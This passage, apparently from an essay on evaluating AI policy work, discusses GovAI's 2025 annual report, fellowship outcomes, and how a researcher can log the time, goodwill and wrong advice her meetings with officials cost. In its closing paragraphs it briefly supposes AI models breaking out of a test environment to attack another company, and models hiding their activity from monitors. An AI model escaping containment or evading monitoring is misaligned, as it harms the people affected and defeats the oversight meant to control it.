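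Outsiders can check the institute's published forecasts against what happened and read documents that cite the institute, such as the philanthropic funder's announcement about AI benchmarks. Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, hopes to publish more case studies, with reasons to believe that the influence was real and did good. In the meantime, the institute could hire an evaluator to interview officials in confidence and publish only totals, such as how many cases were examined and in how many the official agreed that the work had changed something.

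GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives more detail about activities. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, is a London-based non-profit that does research and trains people for careers in AI policy. GovAI calls 2025 its most active year for policy engagement. Its staff gave AI companies feedback on their safety frameworks, advised on how to interpret the EU's AI Act, and went on secondment to Britain's technology department and the OECD, an international body of mostly rich countries. It also held a private reception in Paris and a closed discussion in London, for 10 to 15 experts, about Britain's place in the world of AI.

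In its pages on policy engagement, GovAI doesn't name a decision that changed as a result. It deserves credit for this restraint, since it could easily have claimed a share of several, but donors can't learn from those pages what the meetings achieved. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, nearly twice as much as the year before, though much of that went on research and training.

The report lists 28 publications, reports and working papers, and outsiders can compare their proposals with later laws and company policies. They can also confirm that Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, served as a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It is harder to judge how much credit GovAI deserves for co-written papers. One of the listed papers has 44 authors, so GovAI can claim only a small part of whatever the paper achieved.

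GovAI's director writes that 74 people took part in the three-month fellowship in 2025, while the section on training gives 81. The difference may have a good explanation, such as withdrawals, but the report doesn't include one. GovAI also says that about 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. This doesn't show how much the fellowship helped, because with around 18,000 applications in 2025, GovAI could choose people who were likely to find such jobs anyway. A fairer test would compare the fellows with applicants who only just missed a place. If 50% of those applicants also ended up in the field, the fellowship would have made a difference for about one fellow in ten.

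### Recording harm

Hardly anyone records the harm that contact with officials can do. Oliver and colleagues think that badly planned schemes almost certainly waste time and money and use up goodwill. An official who regrets one meeting may turn away the next academic who asks. They also fear that competition for officials' attention favours researchers at rich universities. They didn't measure these harms, but all are plausible, and a researcher can look for them in her own work.

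A researcher can most easily record how much of officials' time she takes. If she has 12 meetings in a year with two officials for 45 minutes each, she uses 18 hours of their time. If six officials each spend half an hour on a long paper she sent, that adds three hours. The total of 21 hours is about three working days, which the officials could have spent on something else, including talking to someone who knew more. She might decide that improving one paragraph of guidance was worth that time. If nothing came of the meetings, she should ask for fewer next year.

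Lost goodwill is harder to see. The log can show when somebody who used to answer within a day stopped answering, or when a team declined a second meeting. Either may have an innocent explanation, so it helps to ask a knowledge broker, if there is one, whether the officials have complained. They are more likely to complain to the broker than to the researcher.

She should also keep a list of advice that turned out to be wrong. For each piece of advice, she can note what she said, how sure she was, when she learned it was wrong, whether anybody had acted on it and whether she told them about the mistake. Suppose she said in April 2026 that AI models were very unlikely to break out of a test environment and attack another company. By late July she knew this was wrong. If the department had postponed a rule because of her advice, she should record the delay, even if most of her colleagues would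 have given the same advice.

Good advice can also do harm once it becomes a rule. Companies might technically comply with the monitoring guidance by moving the monitor to a separate computer, then stop looking for other ways a model could hide what it was doing. The researcher should investigate such harm as thoroughly as she would a success. If she thinks there is a 43% chance that the rule is in the draft because of her meeting, that estimate applies whether the rule works or backfires.
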